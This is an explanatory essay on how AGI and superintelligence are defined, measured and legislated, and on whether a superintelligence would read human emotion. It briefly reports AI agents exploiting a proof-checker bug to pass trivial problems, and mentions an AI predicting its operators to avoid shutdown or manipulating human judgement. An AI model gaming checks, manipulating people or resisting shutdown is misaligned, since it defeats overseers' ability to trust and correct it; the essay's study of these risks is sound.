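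The usual definitions of superintelligence also require superiority in "virtually all" domains rather than all. Suppose that a machine beats the best human by 0.3 on 19 tasks out of 20 but trails by 0.5 on the other, comforting the bereaved. Neither is ahead on every task, so we need weights again to compare them overall. The human comes out ahead only if comforting the bereaved carries more than 37.5% of the total weight. Most people would probably call this machine more intelligent overall, even without agreeing on exact weights. But they could not infer from "more intelligent" that it would be good at comforting the bereaved.

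I think this reply refutes the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. It does not show that anyone can build a system that is ahead on every dimension, and Kelly doubts that anyone can. He compares broad intelligence to a Swiss army knife, which does many things but none very well, and argues that engineers always face trade-offs. That argument looks weaker now than it did in 2017. According to Genewein and colleagues, current AI models are already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to count as AGI.

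### Specialists and generalists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, give a more technical version of the trade-off argument. They argue that human intelligence is not general. Evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and we overlook other tasks because we can't see our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people, since a program that easily beats him is not particularly hard to write.

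Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They think the brain is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides may be right, because Hassabis and Musk are setting those limits aside. The dispute matters less for superintelligence than it seems, because the usual definitions compare a system with humans, whose performance would be easier to exceed if they are narrow specialists.

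Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method works best for every problem. They add that a system with finite energy can devote almost none of it to each of infinitely many tasks, so they reject the Legg-Hutter definition as unachievable. Legg and Hutter had already responded to the theorem in 2007, pointing out that its standard versions count all problems equally, whereas their score gives simpler environments more weight. This answers the objection based on the theorem but not the one about energy, which applies to any real machine.

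Limited energy does not rule out superintelligence either. A system that folds both proteins and laundry may well lose to a specialist protein program, as Goldfeder and colleagues expect, but it could still beat every human at both tasks. They also allow that a broad system could match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. Whether this works depends on how well the parts combine. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* imagines two machines scored on three kinds of intelligence, one with 100, 5 and 5 and the other with 5, 100 and 5. Combined perfectly, they would score 100, 100 and 5, but the essay supposes that they might score only 21, 21 and 5. In that case, it suggests, the most dangerous AI might have very little general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one narrow skill. If that skill were persuasion, the system could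 be dangerous without being superintelligent.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they would measure by how quickly a system learns new tasks. The system must be able to adapt to "exceed humans at any task humans can do", and also to learn useful tasks that humans can't do. Although they emphasise specialisation, their definition is about as broad as most definitions of superintelligence. The main difference is that the system must be able to learn each skill but need not have mastered them all already. For example, it might know nothing about anxious customers today but surpass every salesperson after a short period of training.

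### The mind and its surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher, raised a different objection in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). According to the summary reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he holds that intelligence is "situational" and that general intelligence does not exist. He sees the brain as one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture. He thinks our surroundings, not our brains, currently limit our intelligence.

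A salesperson's success depends partly on the price list, the training manual and the colleague who knows about plumbing. If we credit all that success to his brain, we will overestimate what the same brain, or a faster one, could do alone. This is a good reason to specify what tools each side has in any comparison, as Genewein and colleagues do by limiting their human experts to 2010 technology.

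Chollet also complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owners almost supernatural control over their environment. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that this was a good description of a human as seen by a chimpanzee. He added that the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have magic from the standpoint of 1517. The first comparison supports Yudkowsky, because a chimpanzee would not learn contract law even with a library. The second seems to help Chollet, since human brains changed very little in those 500 years while tools and knowledge changed enormously. Both the mind and its surroundings matter, and an AI connected to the internet inherits much of the same culture that we do.

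### One word, three meanings

Someone who accepts that minds can be ranked may still use "intelligence" inconsistently. One critic says Bostrom uses the word in three senses in his 2014 book: the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks humans can do, a quantity that rises or falls along a single dimension, and skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

The critic argues that Bostrom's case relies on different meanings of "intelligence" at different steps. The idea that a machine could rapidly increase its own intelligence treats intelligence as a single quantity, while the idea that it would be able to manipulate people assumes it has the full range of human abilities. The idea that it might pursue an absurd goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, is most plausible for a pure planner. A machine with every human ability could also reflect on moral dilemmas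 and question its own aims, so the critic thinks it very unlikely to settle on such a goal.

Parts of this criticism have reasonable replies. A machine could improve several abilities at once, so rapid progress doesn't strictly require intelligence to be a single quantity. People with great social skill and a deep knowledge of literature and moral philosophy have also held terrible goals, which suggests that broad ability doesn't guarantee good ones. But the critic is right that skill at planning doesn't automatically include skill with people. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence would manipulate us should either include social ability in the definition or explain how the machine would acquire it.

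### Where other people fit in

In the Legg-Hutter framework, other people and culture are part of an agent's environment. If an agent's reward depends on whether a customer is satisfied, predicting her reactions raises its score, just as predicting the coins does in the coin game. Legg and Hutter treat emotion and consciousness as relevant only so far as they measurably affect performance. An agent gets no credit for sharing the customer's worry unless doing so helps it achieve its goal.

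Social skill gets no special weight and may get very little. A realistic customer presumably takes far more bits to describe than a pair of coins. If describing her takes only 100 more bits, her environment counts for less than a billionth of a billionth as much as the coin game. An agent could therefore be very bad at dealing with people and still score very close to the maximum.

AIXI itself could probably learn to deal with them. Its hypotheses cover every computable environment, including those with people in them, provided that human behaviour is computable. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the parts of its environment that it sees, though it may never explore the rest. It could learn what a worried customer does next by watching customers, without anyone having programmed it to understand worry. Until it had watched some, a human salesperson would have a large advantage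 from being human and having grown up among people.

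## Where general intelligence ends and superintelligence begins

Genewein and colleagues place AGI and ASI on one continuum, so the distance between them depends on where AGI starts. Most definitions of AGI set a minimum but no maximum, so under them every superintelligence is also an AGI. For example, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the physicist Mark Gubrud, who first used the term in 1997, meant systems that "rival or surpass" the human brain.

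### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "autonomous" excludes a brilliant adviser that leaves people to carry out every step. The definition also depends on what people will pay for. If AI made bookkeeping almost free, bookkeeping might no longer count as valuable work, and a machine would get less credit for doing it. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also considered a cruder test, whether an AI can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

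The median-human definition that Genewein and colleagues use does not specify which humans to include. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education on the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions and tools. An examiner would then calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms in each of ten faculties, such as attention, memory and reasoning. A system that was seriously weak in even one faculty would probably fail at some things most people can do.

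Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score this out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten domains derived from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built that theory from a century of statistical work on how people's results on different mental tests correlate.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
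|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Researchers call such an uneven pattern a jagged profile. In AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, two of the paper's contributors described GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. GPT-5 did score about half the points, but that may not mean half the work is done. None of its 30-point gain came from storing memories, where both models scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the score still listed only these two models in August 2026.

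Any single score of intelligence requires a choice of weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal ones but acknowledge that others would be reasonable. They warn that a system with 90 points and no ability to store memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. A system that gets full marks on everything scores 100 under any weights, so the problem disappears at that score.

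Whether AGI has arrived can depend on how it is defined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence supported the claim under a definition based on task performance, but not under the ten-domain score, the levels that Morris and colleagues proposed, or François Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system learns new skills. The result under the economic definition was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

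### Emotional understanding is already required

Social cognition is one of the ten faculties in which Burnell and colleagues think an AGI should match humans. They define it as interpreting social information and responding appropriately in social situations. By this standard, a system that could not tell that the customer in the washing-machine shop was worried would fall short of AGI, even if it were very good at mathematics.

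Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skill across several domains instead of giving it its own. Theory of mind falls under on-the-spot reasoning and is worth 2 of the 100 points. In their sample question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The chips inside are mouldy, and the system has to say whether Mary is likely to know. GPT-4 scored 0 on theory of mind and GPT-5 scored 2.

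Cognitive empathy counts as part of common sense, which is worth another 2 points, and both models got full marks. Recognising emotion in faces comes under visual perception, where GPT-5 got 2 points out of 4. In one of the speed tests, the system has to pick out the angriest-sounding voice.

A system that lost all of these points would still score above 90, so social skill has little weight here, as in the Legg-Hutter score. But a system must score 100 to count as AGI, which it cannot do without social skill.

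Definitions that use the word "most" are looser. A machine could match the median person on most cognitive tasks and still be very bad at comforting the bereaved. A machine that was very bad at dealing with people in general would have more trouble meeting the definition in OpenAI's charter, because selling, teaching, nursing and managing make up a large part of paid work.

Passing the tests may not be enough, however. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a hairdresser who cuts your hair exactly as you asked and then tells you that it looks awful. Nobody would call this intelligent, and the post argues that language models make similar mistakes because they lack something hard to define that most people have. The objection has some force, since GPT-5 got full marks for theory of mind, but working out what someone knows is a different skill from knowing when to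 keep quiet. A good test of social cognition, as Burnell and colleagues define it, would detect the hairdresser's mistake, but they report large gaps in the existing tests.

Reading emotions about as well as an ordinary adult therefore does not distinguish ASI from AGI. A superintelligence would have to read them far better than people do and, by the standard of Genewein and colleagues, better than a large organisation of experts. Having feelings does not distinguish the two either, because none of these definitions requires an AGI to have any. Burnell and colleagues deliberately judge only what a system accomplishes, not how.

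### Why the gap may be short

A system qualifies as AGI when its weakest required ability reaches the human level, and by then its strongest abilities may be far above that level. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics but none for storing memories. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks.

Software also has advantages that grow with computing power. A company that trained an AGI to sell washing machines could copy it, memories included, into every shop in the country overnight, whereas it would have to train each human salesperson separately. It could also run the copies faster, expand their working memory, move them to better hardware and pool what they learned.

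Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains from better chips (1.5 times), greater spending (2.5 times) and more efficient programs (3 times), which gives 11.25, and round down. If this continued, for every copy of a system that developers can run today, they could run a thousand in three years and ten billion in ten years, more than the number of people on Earth. Even if spending stopped growing, the cost of a given AI task would fall about fourfold a year, so one costing $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years.

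Copying an AGI doesn't make any one copy smarter, so the doubt about ten thousand average physicists also applies to copies of a median-level AGI. Genewein and colleagues still find it hard to deny that millions or billions of AGIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's systems, would amount to a superintelligence. The jagged profile of AGI abilities strengthens their case, because the copies would be average only at their worst tasks. It strengthens the case less for problems that depend on one of those weak abilities and can't be divided among the copies.

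### Four routes and seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which developers could follow in parallel.

The most familiar route to superintelligence is scaling: building larger models with more data and more computing power. Performance has improved fairly predictably with all three. But extra computing power does not automatically produce intelligence. Even in chess, examining every possible sequence of moves is infeasible, and progress came from better ways of choosing which moves to examine.

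Researchers could also change the method. Developers currently train a network, freeze its connections and release it, so it does not keep learning on the job as a new employee does. Adding that ability would build on the current approach. A more radical change, such as a switch to hardware that works more like neurons, is almost impossible to forecast.

Many AGIs could also form an organisation more capable than any of its members, as a research institute is. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because people communicate slowly, whereas an AGI chief executive could talk to every employee. But human groups benefit from members with different specialisms, and nobody knows how much near-identical models would gain from working together.

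Finally, AI could improve AI, as Good expected. Genewein and colleagues compare the mechanisms to three kinds of human evolution. Better code and chips resemble genetic evolution. Better data, tools and written knowledge, from which the next generation learns, resemble cultural evolution. The third kind is a better division of labour, which frees up resources for further specialisation. Growth could be faster than exponential if each improvement made the next one come sooner, but it could also slow to a stop. There is no historical precedent for estimating which is more likely.

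They also list seven frictions that might slow progress, and treat the size of each as an open question. Some are possible shortages of data, money, energy and chips. Developers may run out of high-quality human text later this decade, and models trained naively on their own output can get worse. However, AlphaZero reached superhuman level at chess and Go by playing against itself, which suggests that some systems can generate useful data.

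Research may also get harder once the easy discoveries are gone. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues think this might be only a minor obstacle for AI, because if the number of artificial researchers developers could run grew tenfold a year, it would be 18 times as large after little more than a year. Those researchers would still have to wait for experimental results.

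Two other frictions concern what neural networks can learn. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the present approach is insufficient even for AGI, though additions to it may be enough. A more fundamental worry is what they call the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that a system trained on human concepts can recombine them but can't form new ones. They think it highly improbable that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. If AI had to form new concepts by interacting with the physical world, progress would slow to the speed of experiments, since faster computers don't speed up chemical reactions. Learning about people through conversation would presumably slow down too, because people wouldn't talk any faster.

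The difficulty of evaluating a system may matter even more for emotion. Developers improve a system by scoring its attempts, but people cannot easily score work that is better than their own. Systems also learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some others protested, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

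A proof checker can distinguish valid proofs from invalid ones, even when no human could have found the proof. No comparable program can confirm that a customer was worried rather than impatient. AI could therefore become superhuman at mathematics well before anyone knew how to train it to be superhuman at reading people.

Governments or companies might also deliberately slow AI development after an accident or a public backlash, although economic and military competition discourages them from doing so.

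### Classifying the systems of December 2026

| Standard | Do the best current systems meet it? |
|---|---|
| AGI: most economically valuable work | Probably not, though the case is stronger if only work at a computer counts |
| AGI: median human on most cognitive tasks | Borderline |
| AGI: 100 points across ten domains | Almost certainly not |
| AGI: matching adults in all ten faculties | Unknown, because good tests of several faculties are missing |
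| ASI: beating tens of thousands of experts in virtually all domains | No |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence that AI has reached the ASI standard in any domain. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved what a whole field of experts had failed to prove in far more than ten years, and a computer has checked every step. But Alpöge guided the approach, and the result belongs to one domain, while an ASI would need comparable superiority in virtually all of them.

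The median-human standard is the one for which it is hardest to say whether current models qualify. The median person can't prove a nontrivial theorem, and current models do far better than that person on many tasks. But the models are unreliable. Burnell and colleagues note that a system given the same task several times can produce wildly different results, especially if the task has many steps. A single success therefore doesn't show that a system can do a task dependably.

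How much this matters depends on what "median human level" means. People also give inconsistent answers when they are tired or careless, and a definition that covers only "most" tasks can tolerate some weak areas. Genewein and colleagues, whose report includes results from autumn 2026, still don't count current models as AGI. They say the models lack, among other things, robust decision-making in interactive settings and continual learning. A system that could prove theorems would still be of limited use at work if it learned bookkeeping one month and forgot it by the next.

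Memory is also the main obstacle on the ten-domain score. GPT-5 missed 43 points, 10 of them for storing long-term memories. Developers can give a model a searchable store of notes or let it reread very long transcripts, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard both as workarounds that hide the weakness. On that view, a model that relied on them but was perfect at everything else would score 90 and still not be an AGI.

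People who expected to call such systems AGI may suspect that the standard keeps rising. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* makes this complaint, noting that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 attracted little attention when it passed the Turing test in 2025. The complaint is fair about everyday use of "AGI", but it applies less to a published target score, which stays fixed until a model reaches it.

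Forecasters now expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2020. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that the median prediction on Metaculus, a forecasting website, for the arrival of the first general AI system was 2062 in 2020, but 2032 in April 2026. It also cites a 2024 survey of AI researchers in which 63% expected AGI within 20 years.

Survey answers can also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites survey results in which researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The even-odds date for the full automation of labour was 2116. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year difference probably comes from the wording.

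### Lines drawn in law

Lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence must define it in words a court can apply. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US ban in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They define superintelligence in two ways, and a system that fits either definition would be illegal.

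The first definition covers any system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. The word "match" means that it includes AGI, since a system would only have to equal people to qualify. "A broad range" is also a lower bar than "virtually all", and the bill's summary does not specify which humans the system is compared with. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examined a similar claim, about outperforming an educated adult on many tasks. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that the best models already on sale in December 2026 qualify. The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

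The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets a much higher threshold. It describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It calls for a prohibition on building such AI until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. A company that built an AGI at the level of an ordinary adult would break the law that Sanders and Casar propose, but not the statement's proposed prohibition.

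One argument for the lower line is that if developers could turn an AGI into an ASI within months by copying it and speeding it up, a ban that applied only to ASI might come into force too late. But the lower line would also outlaw systems that do ordinary work about as well as people do. The bill already contains a separate measure that could provide more time, a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and review processes in place. Anyone who also supports a permanent ban on AGI would need to justify it with reasons that apply to AGI, not just by calling AGI superintelligence.

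The bill's second definition is based on danger and covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This could include a system that is superhuman at persuasion but mediocre at everything else, which no definition based on broad ability would cover. But undermining a government is much easier than disempowering humanity, and a court would have to decide how much undermining was enough.

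British campaigners have also defined superintelligence by the danger it poses. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* applies the term to systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system must be able to do all three, so a hacking program that stayed under its operators' control would not count. Definitions of this kind avoid having to choose what to compare a system against. However, they depend partly on the system's surroundings, because better computer security or closer supervision could mean the same software no longer qualifies.

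The main British proposal is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill, which would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, it would also monitor and restrict the precursors to superintelligence and begin moving Britain towards leading negotiations on an international agreement. Restricting precursors is another way to deal with a short gap, since it lets regulators act early without classing everything they restrict as superintelligent, but it requires them to define a precursor.

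Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that nobody could control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, and that it would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. It is considering narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). In January it had told the House of Lords that the definition of superintelligence was still under debate, in an answer reproduced by Westminster Brief. The bill is unlikely to settle that debate in law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that Parliament very rarely passes bills like this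 one, introduced by individual members without government backing.

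## Why a superintelligence is expected to read human emotion

Lawmakers have not settled what a superintelligence is, but people commonly expect one to read feelings better than humans do. The case for this can rest on the definition of the word, how useful the ability would be, or how developers train AI, but only the argument from training explains where the ability would come from.

### The argument from definition

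Understanding other people is a cognitive domain, and Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence includes social skills. It seems to follow that a superintelligence would understand people's feelings better than people do.

This follows from the definition of the word, so it isn't evidence about what anyone will build. Every decathlon champion can pole-vault, because the pole vault is one of the ten events, but that is no reason to think the fastest runner in your town can. Similarly, a machine that outdid every scientist but misread people might not count as a superintelligence, but it would still have all its other abilities.

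"Virtually all" also allows exceptions, and reading feelings could be one of them. Even a system that outperformed people at everything would only have to read feelings better than they do. If people often misjudge each other, it could be much better than they are and still often be wrong.

### The argument from usefulness

A system that can predict people can more easily reach almost any goal that involves them. An AI that helps run a hospital would need to anticipate which patients will understate their pain, and one trying to avoid being switched off would need to anticipate what its operators will do. Feelings matter to both predictions because they affect how people act.

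Some of the best support for this argument comes from *Thoughts on Human Models*, in which Kumar and Garrabrant ask whether developers could build AGI that contains no models of people. They thought this might be safer, partly because a system with a good psychological model of us could predict what we would overlook and how we would react, which would make manipulating us much easier. Its work would also be harder to check. Suppose an AI designs a transit network for a new city and the plan looks good. If the AI knows nothing about human judgement, the plan probably looks good because it is good, but if the AI knows what people tend to approve of, the plan may only look good.

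A superintelligence that knew nothing about people would be hard to build and use. It is difficult even to specify a task like planning a passenger railway without describing the people who will ride the trains. The system could avoid this problem by working only on theorems or precision manufacturing, but somebody would still have to turn its results into things people want. Even a set of abstract puzzles contains some information about whoever designed it.

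Reading emotion could be useful to a superintelligence and still be beyond its ability. Knowing next week's lottery numbers would also help with almost any goal, but that doesn't make them predictable. Predicting people also doesn't always require reading their feelings. A shop's sales records might show that customers who ask twice about leaks tend to buy the warranty, and a program could use that pattern without inferring any emotion. This works as long as new customers resemble old ones. In an unfamiliar situation, a system would need some account of why people feel and act as they do.

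### From an event to an expression

Psychologists break emotion into steps. When something happens to a person, she evaluates it in light of what she wants, believes and expects, a step called appraisal. Appraisal produces a feeling, which affects her face, her voice and what she does next.

Knowing what happened to someone is not enough to tell how they feel, because emotion also depends on how they appraise the event. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) gives the example of a poor exam result, which may sadden a student who takes it as proof of personal failure but make another determined to improve.

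Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, wrote test stories around these steps. In one of them Amy applies to two colleges and gets into only one. Appraisal theory predicts her emotion from whether it was the college she wanted and whether she thinks she could influence the decision:

| | Amy thinks she had influence | Amy thinks it was mostly chance |
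|---|---|---|
| **She got the college she wanted** | Joyful | Grateful |
| **She got the other college** | Frustrated | Disappointed |

Two yes-or-no questions summarize a mind only crudely. Gandhi and colleagues mention research that identified 47 dimensions of appraisal and related them to 63 emotions and similar states. They also wrote stories about whether an outcome was safe and whether the person expected it, and the emotion the theory predicted for these matched people's answers only about 41% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. Appraisal clearly matters, but nobody has fully worked out which appraisals lead to which feelings.

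Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), in *Affective cognition*, measured how people infer someone's feelings from an event. They showed observers a stick figure spinning a wheel for cash prizes and asked how the figure felt. The ratings depended on how much the figure won and how that compared with the wheel's average payout. For a given prize, each dollar below the average lowered the figure's rated happiness about 2.4 times as much as each dollar above it raised it. The observers apparently expected a disappointment to affect the figure more than a pleasant surprise of the same size.

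### Working back from a smile

In everyday life an observer often sees the expression first and has to work back to the feeling. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the correct way to do this:

P(joy | smile) = P(smile | joy) × P(joy) / P(smile)

The left side is the probability that someone who is smiling feels joy. P(smile | joy) is the probability that a joyful person smiles. P(joy), the prior, is how likely joy was before the observer saw the smile, and P(smile) is how likely a smile was overall.

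Suppose a person feels either joy or distress, with equal probability, and smiles with a probability of 0.8 under joy and 0.2 under distress. The overall probability of a smile is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the person smiles, the probability of joy is 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%.

Now suppose the person has just failed an exam, which lowers the prior for joy to 10%. The probability of joy given the smile becomes 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. The smile has tripled the probability of joy, but distress is still more than twice as likely.

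The observer gets the 10% by reasoning forwards from the failed exam to how the student probably appraises it, and then to how she probably feels. If the observer learns that she only took the exam to please her father and already has a job that doesn't require it, the prior might rise to 60%. The same smile would then make joy 86% likely. An observer therefore has to reason forwards from the event as well as backwards from the expression, and misjudging what the student wanted can matter more than misreading her face.

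Observers can also infer from a person's emotions what that person wanted or believed. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) gives the example of someone who looks surprised and happy on receiving a gift, which lets us infer that they wanted it but didn't expect it. If the customer in the washing-machine shop relaxes on hearing that the guarantee covers leaks, the salesperson learns that she was worried about leaks, not the price.

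People's judgements fit this account quite well. In another experiment, Ong and colleagues hid the result of the spin, showed a new group of observers how the figure felt, and asked which of three prizes it had won. They used Bayes' rule to predict the answers from the first group's ratings. The predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual answers, where 1 would be perfect.

The researchers also paired prizes with computer-generated faces at random, so a figure might scowl after a big win. A model that combined both clues, giving more weight to the clearer one, again had a correlation of 0.81 with people's judgements. The correlation was 0.73 for a model that used only the face and 0.69 for one that used only the prize.

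Words were more complicated. Observers rated a figure that said "dang" at 2.7 out of 9 for happiness, and one that had won a particular prize at 8.2. When the figure won that prize and said "dang", the rating was 8.8, higher than for either alone, presumably because many observers took the word as a joke or an exaggeration. A formula that treats the word and the prize as separate clues cannot produce this result, because an observer also has to know how people talk.

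### Guilt, envy and a television game

A stick figure at a wheel makes no choices and affects nobody else, so observers have little reason to attribute guilt or envy to it. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) used a British game show instead. Two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

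Their program starts with a player's choice and infers what he probably wanted and expected, including how much he cared about fairness and his reputation. It then appraises the outcome from his point of view, comparing it with what he expected and with what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. It predicts the strength of 20 emotions from these appraisals.

The program's predictions agreed closely with those of human observers, scoring 0.85 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. The score fell to 0.76 when the researchers stopped the program from inferring anything from the player's choice, and to 0.66 when it assumed that players cared only about money. Money alone cannot explain why observers expected about as much joy from a player who split and took home half the pot as from one who stole and took home all of it.

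None of these experiments tested whether the observers were right. The figures at the wheel were drawings, so they had no feelings to check the observers' judgments against. Houlihan and colleagues state that they were modelling people's intuitive theory of emotion, not testing its accuracy, and they note that people make systematic errors in some settings. A machine that reproduced this reasoning perfectly would make the same errors.

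### The argument from training

A language model learns to predict text, and much of that text is by or about people with feelings. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, point out that a frustrated customer phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents the customer's emotional state should predict her words better. Text also covers every step from event to expression, which is more than a salesperson is told about a customer. A novelist may tell us that a letter came, that the heroine took it as a betrayal, that she was furious, and that she smiled at the messenger anyway.

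Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for representations of emotion inside one of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, recorded the internal activity typical of each emotion, and checked when the same patterns appeared in other text. The patterns tracked meaning as well as emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking the painkiller Tylenol. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" pattern became stronger, although the user still said they felt great. In another test, a passage described two people in different moods, and when it later mentioned one of them again, the pattern for that person's mood returned.

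Other researchers have found similar structures. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, report an internal map of emotions that held up across eight datasets in five languages. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) describes work in which altering a model's representation of an appraisal changed the emotion the model inferred. This suggests at least some models use appraisal as a step in inferring emotion and don't just match situations to emotion words.

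*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the patterns found in the Anthropic research may be abstract concepts of emotions rather than emotional states. Concepts may be enough for reading other people's feelings, unless understanding a feeling requires having it. The paper's other objection, which matters more here, is that human emotions vary from person to person and occasion to occasion, so a single consistent pattern for fear might capture the general idea but miss how a particular person is afraid.

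The evidence on hidden feelings is weaker. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to use the model's internal activity to identify which of 15 emotions a character felt. It was right 76% of the time when the character was hiding the emotion, compared with about 7% for guessing. But each scenario began by describing what the character felt, so the model did not have to detect it. On ordinary documents, the classifier responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, and the researchers were reluctant to draw conclusions from it.

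A more basic problem is that text records what people write about feelings, which can differ from how they behave when they have them. In *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Picard, McDuff and Hoque compared acted frustration with real frustration. According to Live Science's *Frustrated?*, 90% of participants did not smile when they acted frustrated. When they then filled in a long online form that deleted their answers after they pressed "submit", 90% smiled.

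Fiction writers may well make the same mistake as the actors. A system that learned from them might put the probability of a smile under distress at 0.1 when the true figure was 0.9. It would then calculate a 47% chance that the student who failed her exam felt joy, instead of the correct 9%. We can't infer from one annoying form how often people smile after failing exams, but the example shows how far a wrong assumption can skew the result even when the calculation is perfect.

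Text can also correct such mistakes, since it includes diaries, confessions and published research on frustrated smiles. Developers can add video and sound as well. The argument from training is therefore the strongest of the three, although it applies only to systems that learn from people. Kumar and Garrabrant note that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop models of humans. Today's leading models learn from human text, so a superintelligence developed from them would probably start with a broad knowledge of human feelings. Whether it would far exceed human skill is less certain, because developers would need a way to tell its better guesses from its worse ones.

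### What more intelligence would add

A more capable system could use more signals at once. Live Science reports that frustrated and delighted smiles look much alike in still pictures but develop differently on video. A person busy talking may miss the difference, while a machine could follow the smile, the voice and the choice of words together.

Each new clue changes the odds. After the smile, the odds of joy for the student who failed are 4 to 9. If her voice also shakes, and a shaky voice is three times as likely under distress as under joy, the odds fall to 4 to 27, a probability of about 13%. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the clues are independent given the feeling. Someone putting on a brave face may produce a smile, a bright voice and a joke, all for the same reason. An observer who counted them as three separate signs of joy would become very confident and could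 easily be wrong. Judging better which clues share a cause might help an observer as much as sharper senses.

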